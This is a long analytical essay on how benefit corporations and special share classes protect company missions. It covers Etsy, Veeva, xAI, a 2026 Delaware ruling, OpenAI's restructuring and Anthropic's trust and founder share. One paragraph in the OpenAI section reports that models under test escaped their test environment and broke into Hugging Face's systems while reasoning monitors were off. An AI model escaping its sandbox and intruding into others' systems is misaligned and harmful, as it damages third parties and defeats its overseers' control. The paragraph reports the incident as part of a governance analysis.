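A "B Corp" is a company certified by B Lab, a private nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental performance. PBC status is a legal form, and a company can adopt it without passing such an assessment. People often confuse the two, partly because B Lab has campaigned for benefit corporation laws and requires some of the companies it certifies to adopt the legal form.

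Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, lost its B Corp certification because of that requirement. It had been certified since 2012 but was an ordinary Delaware corporation. When it prepared to list its shares in 2015, keeping the certification would have required a 90% vote to convert to a benefit corporation after the listing, as Posner (2015) pointed out. Delaware lowered the requirement to two-thirds that year, but Etsy still didn't convert.

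In November 2017, shortly before B Lab's deadline, chief executive Josh Silverman announced that Etsy would give up its certification. He called conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies", according to EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*. He also said that Etsy's score had improved at every assessment, so a failing score was not the reason it lost certification. The same day, the New York Times reported that the company had become more focused on profit under Silverman.

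Etsy's board never put the question to shareholders, so we can't tell whether the legal difficulty was its real reason. Silverman was right that no listed company had yet converted. Etsy could give up its certification without a shareholder vote, whereas a PBC needs one to end its legal status. Certification is therefore easier to abandon, though it tests a company's conduct more closely.

### Veeva's conversion and xAI's exit

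Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC in February 2021. Veeva (2021) reported that 99% of voting shareholders supported the change. It had about 136 million ordinary shares and 15 million shares with ten votes each, so holders of the high-vote shares had 52% of the votes and could have passed the proposal alone. But even if all the opposing votes came from ordinary shares, only about 2% of those shares opposed it.

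Veeva asked its investors to give up little when it proposed converting to a benefit corporation. It told them that the conversion would not reduce their rights, and that drug companies would be more willing to rely on its software for decades if the law required Veeva to consider those companies' interests. Shareholders could vote yes purely because they expected higher profits.

Shareholders had much less success when they proposed conversion themselves. In 2021 they did so at 15 companies. All the boards opposed the proposals, which generally got little support, according to Faegre Drinker's *Shareholder Proposals Requesting Conversion to Public Benefit Corporations*. The boards' objections included the cost and the lack of court rulings on how to balance the interests.

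Elon Musk's AI company xAI was founded in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, where state law required it to publish a yearly report on its public impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. In May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, xAI ended that status without announcing it. The change became widely known only in 2025, when CNBC reported it from records at Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

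Anyone could have found the filing earlier, but few people check whether a company is still a benefit corporation. A private company in Delaware could give up the status just as quietly, since only its directors and stockholders have to know.

### How benefit corporations have fared

Benefit corporations have been common among small new companies but rare on the stock market. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations 90 Days Out* (Plerhoples, 2014) counted 55 in Delaware within three months of the law taking effect, but after ten years only 19 had ever been listed.

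*Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026) followed companies that started in California in 2012 and 2013. By 2025, 18 of 99 benefit corporations were still active (18.2%), compared with 34 of 138 ordinary corporations (24.6%). With samples this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 17 percentage points lower for benefit corporations to 4 points higher. Among companies that closed, the median life was 987 days for benefit corporations and 1,031 days for ordinary corporations.

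These results suggest that the legal form doesn't usually decide whether a startup survives, though they can't rule out a sizeable disadvantage. They also don't show how well the missions survived, because the study counted a company as a survivor if it was still registered as active, whatever it was doing.

Venture capitalists invest in PBCs. *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), a study of these investments by Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, concluded that the form was gaining acceptance but may be a secondary factor in investors' decisions. That would make sense if investors expect PBC status to restrict them very little.

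### The first ruling on the duty to balance

A court first directly interpreted Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) law in July 2026, 13 years after it took effect. The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, came from a financing that transferred control of a mission-driven company to its lenders.

MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, failed to raise new equity in late 2024, and its debt agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025. Two lenders that already owned 25.5% of its common stock offered new money in return for the right to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round in 2021. Full conversion would raise their stake to about 85%. They also got the right to name a majority of the board (seven directors) and vetoes over new shares, mergers,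 charter changes, and the hiring and firing of managers.

A committee of three independent directors looked for better offers and then approved the deal. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the search had been too limited. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must try to get stockholders the best price reasonably available, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the Court of Chancery held that this rule can't apply to PBC directors because the law requires them to balance price against other interests.

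The court then dismissed the claims. The stockholders accepted that the committee had no conflict of interest, so they had to show that it was uninformed or that no sensible person would have approved the deal. To show that it was uninformed, they also had to allege that it failed to inform itself about the public benefit and the other people affected, but they had criticised only the search for a better price.

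The court left open whether it might examine the sale of a PBC more closely in another case. It also suggested that the committee's process would have passed a stricter test, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

No one in the case represented the students whom MPower exists to help. The deal may well have been good for them, since MPower might otherwise have run out of money. But PBC status did not stop the company's financiers from taking control, and it protected the directors who agreed to the deal. With 85% of the shares and a majority of the board, the financiers could also end the PBC status themselves.

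Conversion would also make the balancing duty harder for the other stockholders to enforce. Their combined stake would fall from 74.5% to about 15%, so someone who owned 9% before the deal would own 1.8% after it, too little to sue alone.

### A permission or a shield?

Critics argue that benefit corporation status mostly permits companies to do good if they already want to. The law professor Michael Dorff calls benefit corporation laws "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees but is more pessimistic about the laws, writing that at best they help companies that wish to behave responsibly.

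The Harvard law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made a similar complaint about a 2019 statement in which 181 chief executives promised to serve workers and communities as well as shareholders, calling it "largely for show". A legal duty adds much less credibility to such promises than its wording suggests when the intended beneficiaries can't enforce it, although supporters of PBCs say the duty makes the promises credible.

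The permission itself adds little in everyday business, because ordinary companies already have most of it. As Dammann notes, an ordinary board can usually protect workers or customers by saying that this serves stockholders in the long run. That argument stops working when the company sells control for cash, because those stockholders will no longer own shares in it.

PBC status matters most in such a sale. Suppose Fernhill's board has decided to sell and has two cash offers. One buyer would pay $3 billion and triple the prices, and the other would pay $2 billion and keep them low. An ordinary company's directors would have to take the $3 billion. After *Drakes Landing*, a PBC's directors can choose the lower offer if they are disinterested and have informed themselves about all three interests. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) compares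 this protection to the business judgment rule, under which courts normally don't second-guess directors' decisions. It advises boards to record in their minutes how they considered each interest.

The directors would have the same protection if they chose the $3 billion. Benefit corporation status can therefore protect a board that is committed to the company's mission, as its defenders argue, but the critics are right that it doesn't commit the company to that mission.

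PBC status protects that board only from lawsuits. An activist investor who wants higher prices can still persuade the other stockholders to elect new directors, and the new directors will have the same legal protection when they raise prices. Dammann found that listed PBCs were not significantly more likely than similar ordinary companies to have charter terms that make directors harder to replace. At Fernhill the trust would provide protection against replacement, because the common stockholders cannot vote out the three directors it elects. PBC status would make it much harder for stockholders to sue those directors for turning down the higher offer.

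## Moving the business into a new legal entity: OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

A control right usually covers one company, and that company can move its business to another. The trust at Fernhill, the hypothetical hearing-aid company, elects three of the company's five directors. If Fernhill moves its designs, engineers and customer contracts to a second company, the trust still elects three of Fernhill's directors, but Fernhill no longer makes hearing aids.

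Each step in such a move can look harmless. Suppose Fernhill moves its whole business into a new wholly owned subsidiary, Fernhill Devices. Delaware law normally requires a stockholder vote before a company sells substantially all its assets, but not before it transfers them to a wholly owned subsidiary. The trust's directors agree to the transfer because Fernhill still chooses the subsidiary's board. Fernhill Devices then raises money in four rounds, each selling 20% of the enlarged company. Fernhill's stake falls to 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the new investors together can outvote it. The trust has lost control of the hearing-aid business, though its rights in Fernhill's charter haven't changed.

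A veto over the sale of Fernhill's assets probably would not have helped, because the investors bought new shares in the subsidiary. The trust would also need the right to approve any voting shares a subsidiary issues.

### The health insurers

American nonprofit health insurers made similar moves in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California transferred most of its business to a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and in 1993 sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public. Blue Cross argued that it owed nothing to charity because it was still a nonprofit and controlled WellPoint. The state regulator accepted this at first, but after consumer groups and legislators objected, it demanded that the full value of the business go to charitable purposes. When the conversion was completed in 1996, two new foundations received cash and shares worth more than $3 billion.

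The settlement preserved the charity's money but not its control of the insurer. The foundations made health care grants but did not run the insurer, and the one that held the WellPoint shares had to sell most of them over the following years. This may be a fair exchange for an insurer, since $3 billion of grants can pay for much of what a charitable insurer would have done. It works less well for a charity whose purpose is to control how a company builds something dangerous.

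Regulators could also block a conversion. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner stopped CareFirst, another nonprofit Blue Cross insurer, from becoming a for-profit company and selling itself to WellPoint for about $1.37 billion. He found the price too low and criticised the directors for neglecting the mission of CareFirst, which is still a nonprofit.

But the state can have its own interest in a charity's assets. A 2002 law let New York's Empire Blue Cross convert but directed 95% of the proceeds to the state, partly for health workers' pay, and 5% to a foundation.

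### A charity with a capped-profit business

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware non-stock corporation, according to its registration papers (OpenAI, 2017). It had no shares, so nobody could buy or dilute control of it, and no stockholders who could sue the directors for neglecting its purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign by former OpenAI staff and advocacy groups, quotes that purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

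In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and technology into a limited partnership that could take investors' money. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, which managed the partnership, so the nonprofit could still decide anything about the business. Investors' profits were capped, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that anything above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. The business later moved into limited liability companies that the nonprofit also controlled.

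The nonprofit also reserved artificial general intelligence (AGI) for itself. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept it off the market.

The profit cap weakened first. In 2023, the press reported that it would rise 20% a year from 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers described Microsoft's claim at trial as growing at the same rate. A cap that grows 20% a year doubles in less than four years and is about six times as high after ten. The change left the nonprofit's control intact but made profits above the cap a much more distant prospect.

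### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations". The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and make grants in health care, education and science, much like the foundations that came out of Blue Cross of California. In January 2025 the press put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) estimates this at between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

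Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the conversion since October 2024, with her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she had standing because, under state law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state.

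In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "serious deliberation" and talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general.

That month, Not For Private Gain objected that the new plan still weakened the nonprofit. The old operating agreement had required the business to put the mission first, but a PBC's directors would by default only have to balance it against other interests. In September, OpenAI said the nonprofit would also receive a stake worth more than $100 billion.

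| Structure | What the nonprofit could decide | What it could receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charity, 2015 | Everything | All income |
| Capped-profit business, 2019 | Everything, through its control of the managing entity | About 2% of the equity (as reported in 2023) and all profit above the caps |
| Plan of December 2024 | Little more than any minority shareholder | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion |
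| Recapitalization, October 2025 | Who sits on the company's board, safety and security matters, and a list of vetoes | 26% of the shares and a warrant |

### What the nonprofit can do now

The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. These give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a non-exclusive power to remove them. Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter that stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

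The Foundation's 26% stake was too small to block a two-thirds vote to remove directors by itself, because the other holders had 74%. But about 90% of their shares would have had to vote for removal (66.7 ÷ 74). Investors can therefore remove directors who put the mission first, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists decisions for which the company needs the Foundation's written approval:

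- changing the company's mission or its governance guidelines
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating or issuing other shares that vote in elections of directors, with some exceptions
- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N shares for harm, "including by way of merger or otherwise"

The last item closes the gap that left Warner Communications' preferred stockholders without a vote. One of the exceptions, however, lets the company issue Class B shares to buy other businesses without the Foundation's approval. The list also covers sales of material assets held by subsidiaries, but it doesn't mention new shares issued by a subsidiary. Unless the full documents cover such shares, a move like the one at Fernhill Devices would need approval only if it counted as a sale of the company or its assets.

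The Foundation has more direct power over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The scope of that right depends on earlier practice and on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

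The company's own directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security matters. If delaying a risky model for three months would cost $2 billion, they may not count the $2 billion as a reason to release it. This rule is much stricter than an ordinary PBC's balancing duty, which still governs everything else. It will be hard to enforce, because directors who consider the money can easily give other reasons for their decisions. Not For Private Gain objects that the rule does not explicitly cover areas such as lobbying, where profit and the mission may conflict.

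The company must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two boards disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. This right could be as valuable as some of the vetoes to a guardian that lacks information.

### Notice, duration and the way out

The agreement with California has no end date, and both parties must consent in writing to end it. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice doesn't count as filed until it contains all the required information, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review it.

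The 21 days give California time to act but no veto. Belgium's energy minister had the same amount of time but could oppose a sale directly. An attorney general who objects to a decision at OpenAI would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may take less interest. The agreement's first commitment is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California, which also reflects the state's interest in jobs and tax revenue.

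Delaware obtained similar commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in governance. Between them, the two states also required:

- yearly public reports on progress towards the mission
- regular meetings with the attorney general's office
- a company board with a majority of independent directors, though that board decides who counts as independent
- a second Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board

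The Foundation can still give up its Class N shares. The agreement protects its control "so long as" it holds them, and leaves the decision to relinquish them, "if ever", to the Foundation's board. A majority of that board would normally be enough, and most of its members also sit on the company's board. Giving up the shares would almost certainly count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice. The directors would also have to show that they had acted for the mission. Investors cannot force the Foundation to give up the shares, but they can offer it something in return.

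### The price of the profit cap

The recapitalization replaced the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps with ordinary shares, a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at closing. The nonprofit also received a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would require growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

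Some invented figures show what the nonprofit exchanged. Suppose the caps for all investors and staff add up to $1 trillion, and the nonprofit has a 2% stake below the caps and receives everything above them. Leaving out the warrant, it would receive these amounts from the company's total payouts:

| Total payouts | 2019 terms | 2025 terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
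| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,020 billion | $1,300 billion |

The old terms are better for the nonprofit once payouts exceed the caps by about a third. If $0.5 trillion and $5 trillion were the only possible results, the old terms would be worth more on average as long as the larger had more than about a 4% chance. People who expect OpenAI to build AGI therefore have the most reason to think the nonprofit sold too cheaply. According to Transformer, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

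But the caps were due to rise. After ten years of 20% growth, caps of $1 trillion would reach $6.2 trillion. The nonprofit would then get $100 billion of a $5 trillion payout under the old terms, compared with $1.3 trillion under the new ones. In that case, most of the loss dates from 2023, when the caps began to loosen, and the 2025 exchange recovered some of it. Outsiders can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth without knowing the actual caps and the size of the warrant.

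The warrant also gives the Foundation a financial reason to want fast growth. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could influence the safety committee's decisions about whether to delay a model.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court. He had donated $38 million to the nonprofit, and he argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by moving its staff and technology into a business that enriched them. In November 2024 he asked a federal court in California to block an early version of the recapitalization, and the judge refused.

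The court also ruled that Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf. He continued with his own claims, and in January 2026 he asked for more than $100 billion from the nonprofit for himself. Three weeks before the trial, he asked instead that the money be returned to the nonprofit, Sam Altman be removed, and the 2025 recapitalization be reversed. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) replied that California law lets only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal. It added that Musk's own expert on nonprofits had said he was concerned with earlier restructurings and "not this [2025] transaction itself".

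On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict therefore did not settle whether the restructuring was proper. But it does show that a donor who waits until the combined effect of several gradual steps is obvious may miss the deadline to sue. Musk said he recognised the breach only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, although OpenAI had created the for-profit business in 2019. The ruling on standing also left protecting the nonprofit largely to the attorneys general, since its directors were unlikely to sue themselves.

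### The 2026 round and a possible listing

OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round at the end of March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon agreed to provide $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

If all $122 billion bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%, worth $190 billion. That fits the roughly $200 billion figure OpenAI's lawyers used at the trial. Parameter reported an unofficial ownership table showing the Foundation with 25.8%, or about $220 billion. The higher figure is hard to believe, because it would mean the largest funding round in the company's history had barely diluted the Foundation.

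Dilution doesn't change the Class N power to appoint directors, but it makes it slightly easier for other stockholders to remove them. With the Foundation at 22%, removing a director would take the votes of about 86% of the other shares instead of 90%.

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported that the company had not decided on a date and said "it may be a while". By September, the press expected a listing in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain (2026) knew of no change to the company's charter since the recapitalization, but asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing.

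### Did the attorneys general save the nonprofit's control?

Delaware's account supports the view that they did. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and OpenAI changed it after what Jennings's office calls "engagement and prompting". The reported value of the nonprofit's stake also rose from $30 billion to $130 billion during the negotiations, although part of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), acknowledged that the talks had led to several changes and wrote that these had improved OpenAI.

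OpenAI's managers may have had their own reasons to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk. A board that appoints itself through a friendly foundation is hard for any outsider to replace. This could explain why OpenAI accepted the appointment power, but it doesn't explain the notice requirements or the rule against considering profit in safety decisions, which look much more like the attorneys general's work.

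Critics reply that the attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control in name only. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called that control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit tried to in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, but had to take him back within days.

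The nonprofit has also lost powers that nobody disputes it once had. It used to control the management of the whole business, and it could withhold AGI from Microsoft. Microsoft's access now includes AGI, and an independent panel must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has built AGI.

There is some evidence that the safety committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial that it had formally asked for delays to models twice, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. It may have met none because management accepts its authority, or because it has so far asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

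In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests in late June but advised that the tests did not have to be stopped. OpenAI was not running its tools for monitoring the models' reasoning on those tests. Nobody outside the company knows whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

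The same review found no public evidence that the Foundation had its own staff to oversee the company. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the Foundation's directors see their job as making grants and leaving safety to the company, the committee's power to halt a release will matter only when the company brings it a problem.

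The attorneys general preserved a control right, since the Foundation can now stop a release and could not have done so under the December 2024 plan. It is less clear whether the Foundation would stop a release that management badly wanted. The best evidence would be the committee's records, especially any that show whether either of its two formal delays went against management's wishes and cost the company a significant amount. What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack would also matter. If it knew about the warning signs and let the tests continue, its judgment was poor. If it didn't know, it lacked the information it needed to use its authority.

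The contract that defines "safety and security" would show how many decisions fall under the committee's authority. The old caps and the terms of the warrant would show whether the nonprofit received a fair price for its economic rights. OpenAI can keep most of this private for now, but a prospectus would have to describe the rights of each class of shares, including what could end the Class N powers.

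## Adding new control rights on top of old ones: Anthropic's trust and founder share

Anthropic created new classes of shares rather than moving its business into new companies, as OpenAI did to change its guardian's powers. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, its guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, kept the right to elect most of the board, and the seven co-founders received a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. That share could help the trust by keeping investors from taking control, but it could also help the founders resist the trust, whose job includes overseeing them.

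### The trust as Anthropic set it up

Anthropic created the trust's special shares, Class T, when it closed a funding round in May 2023. The trust is a purpose trust, and its shares let it elect and remove directors but pay it nothing. Anthropic said in its founding statement that this right would grow as the company passed set dates or raised set amounts of money. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust would elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three. The charter scheduled the last step for May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition took effect first, and in November 2024 the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

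Founders usually lose board seats when they raise outside money, but each large funding round brought Anthropic's trust closer to a board majority. For the first year and a half, the trust's directors still could not have outvoted the rest of the board.

The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions. loops found that, under the charter that applied before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trust has no veto of its own over either, but notice gives it time to act through its directors. An ordinary product launch may not count as a transfer, in which case the trust would depend on its directors to tell it about a risky one.

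Stockholders could override the trust through the "failsafe", which press reports in 2026 still said required 85% of the general vote. But the 2024 charter also required the approval of three-quarters of the board. On today's board of seven, that would mean six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. Investors could not have used the failsafe if the trust's directors opposed it, though the trust agreement might have given them another way to override the trust.

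### What outsiders could check, and when

By October 2026 the charter had no such override. It let Class T stock become ordinary common stock only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes, loops found. Any way of dismantling the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026. Its plan to give the founders extra votes became public on 18 August, when *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported it. The public filing followed on 26 October, and Rijo lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among its 33 exhibits. Investors therefore could not read the trust agreement until 24 days before trading began, three years after Anthropic had announced the trust.

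### Five classes of shares

Lichtenberg points out that Anthropic now has five classes of common stock and that only Class A was for sale to the public. The cover page of the company's filing describes all five.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
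| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors and decides stockholder proposals. The founders' percentage is based on the total voting power of the stock that votes on these matters, so Anthropic cannot dilute it by selling more Class A shares or by creating another class that votes alongside them. When partners sell Class N shares and the shares become Class A, the 49.9% is only divided among more people.

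The trust lost no seats in the listing. According to Zinner, it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. The general vote now also fills the seat that used to belong to preferred stockholders, so the founders' extra influence came from the investors.

According to Zinner, filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Whoever holds that approval could deny the trust a working majority by refusing its proposed director, since the seat would stay empty until the two agreed.

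The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The committee receives advance notice when the trustees choose a new trustee, which lets one of the company's most senior executives comment on the people who will oversee her before they take office. The committee cannot veto the choice, because the trustees decide by majority vote.

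### How the founders vote and when their share ends

The founders hold their share through the Founder LLC, a company they jointly own. A majority of them directs its vote, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Four founders can therefore decide any general vote while all seven remain, and two could do so if only three were left.

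If the founders fail to reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Seven founders can tie on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains, but if one left, the remaining six could split three-three. Investors who wanted to win a vote would then need to persuade only three founders, because a tie would leave the decision to Class A.

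Founders lose their place in the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are dismissed for "cause". Once two or fewer founders or successors remain, a transition period begins, after which the share expires. If each founder has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, and nobody replaces them, it would take about 20 years before the transition period was more likely than not to have begun. At 10% a year, it would take just under ten. The founders' control could easily outlast the usual fixed-date sunset, and successors could extend it further.

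The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charitable causes. This reduces what they stand to gain from a higher share price, but a founder can sometimes give shares to charity and still control the votes. Rijo found two contracts that irrevocably let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares held by two charities. Any Class A votes from those shares count towards the 49.9%, so they would matter most when the founders disagree.

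After the founder share expires, the board divides into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms, so only two or three of the seven seats would come up for election each year. By default, Delaware law also lets stockholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause. If the three seats that the trust doesn't control fell into different groups, investors would need three annual elections to replace all three. This would slow a hostile buyer and also make a poor director harder to remove.

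### Who must agree to change the trust's rights

A charter amendment that took away the trust's seats would need the approval of the board and the general vote. It would also need the trust's approval, because it would harm Class T's special rights. The trust's directors make up a majority of a full board, and the founders hold a majority of the general vote. So neither investors nor founders could remove Class T by amending the charter without the trust's consent. Stokel-Walker likewise writes that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

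The founders' votes can also stop the trust from gaining new powers. If the trustees wanted the right to halt a model's release, as OpenAI's safety committee can, their directors could propose an amendment, but four founders could defeat it.

For other decisions, giving control rights to two groups protects the mission better. The founders and the trust's directors would both have to support a merger or an amendment ending Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Few other listed benefit corporations have protected that status so well.

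But there is a route besides the charter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. Employees would take part through their Class E shares, which Popular AI describes as voting on "specified protections". The filing's cover page mentions only "certain limited matters". The evidence for the override is therefore a secondary account of the filing, and the trust's security would depend on how large an employee majority the override needs.

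The charter also provides for Class T stock to disappear or pass to someone who isn't bound by the mission. If either happened, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit, according to KSL, but those provisions are a much weaker protection than the trust.

### Investors against the trust

The trust's four directors could vote to delay a profitable model for six months, and the share price could fall by a third. Such a conflict is plausible because Anthropic will probably ask investors for patience in its first years as a listed company while it spends billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

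Investors could do little about the delay by voting. Even if every Class A share voted the same way, they would have 49.9% of the general vote, too little to elect a single director or pass a resolution against the founders. Amazon and Google, which own 28% of the company between them, could not add votes because their shares have no general votes. A large enough stockholder could sue the directors for failing to balance the company's interests, but would probably lose.

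The founder share would also protect the trust from the old failsafe, if some version survives and still requires 85% of the general vote. Investors could not reach 85% without the founders, and the founders would need another 34.9% of the general vote, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

If the founders were evenly split, however, investors could win the general vote and replace the three directors outside the trust's control. The trust's four directors would still be a majority without the founder share's help, so the delay would stand. Investors would have to apply pressure in other ways, such as selling their shares or demanding better terms the next time Anthropic needed money.

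### Founders against the trust

A harder conflict would arise if the trust's directors concluded that Dario Amodei had misled them about a model's dangers. With all seven seats filled, they could dismiss him as chief executive by four votes to three. The founders could not remove those four directors, and enlarging the board would not let the founders outvote them, because the trust has a right to a majority of the authorised seats.

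The founders' 50.1% would still let them keep Amodei on the board as one of the three directors they elect. If the dismissal was not for "cause", he might also stay in the Founder LLC and help direct its vote. The new chief executive would then work with a predecessor who was still a director and six founders who might want him back. Whether he stayed in the LLC could depend on who decides what counts as cause. The trust's directors could use a serious dismissal to remove a founder from the LLC as well if the board decides, but the other founders could protect a colleague if the decision is theirs.

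An empty seat would be a bigger problem, because the motion to dismiss would fail with three votes on each side. The founders would therefore gain a great deal if they held the additional approval over one of the trust's seats, or if filling it took several months.

The conflict could also be over a release the board never had a chance to stop. Bilanz describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only through its directors. According to Popular AI, the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule in the prospectus that lets the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Without such a rule, the founders could release the model first, and the trust's directors would then have to order its withdrawal.

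Anthropic has partly addressed this with a safety and risk committee of the board. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust appears to have elected. They are well placed to learn about a risky release early if management brings it to the committee. Neither has a background in AI safety, so they would also need technical advice from someone besides the founders.

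### Founders and employees against the trust

OpenAI's board gave way in November 2023 because its staff might have left for Microsoft. If the dismissal went through at Anthropic and the staff sided with Amodei, they and the founders might not need such a threat. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, they could overrule the trust with a vote.

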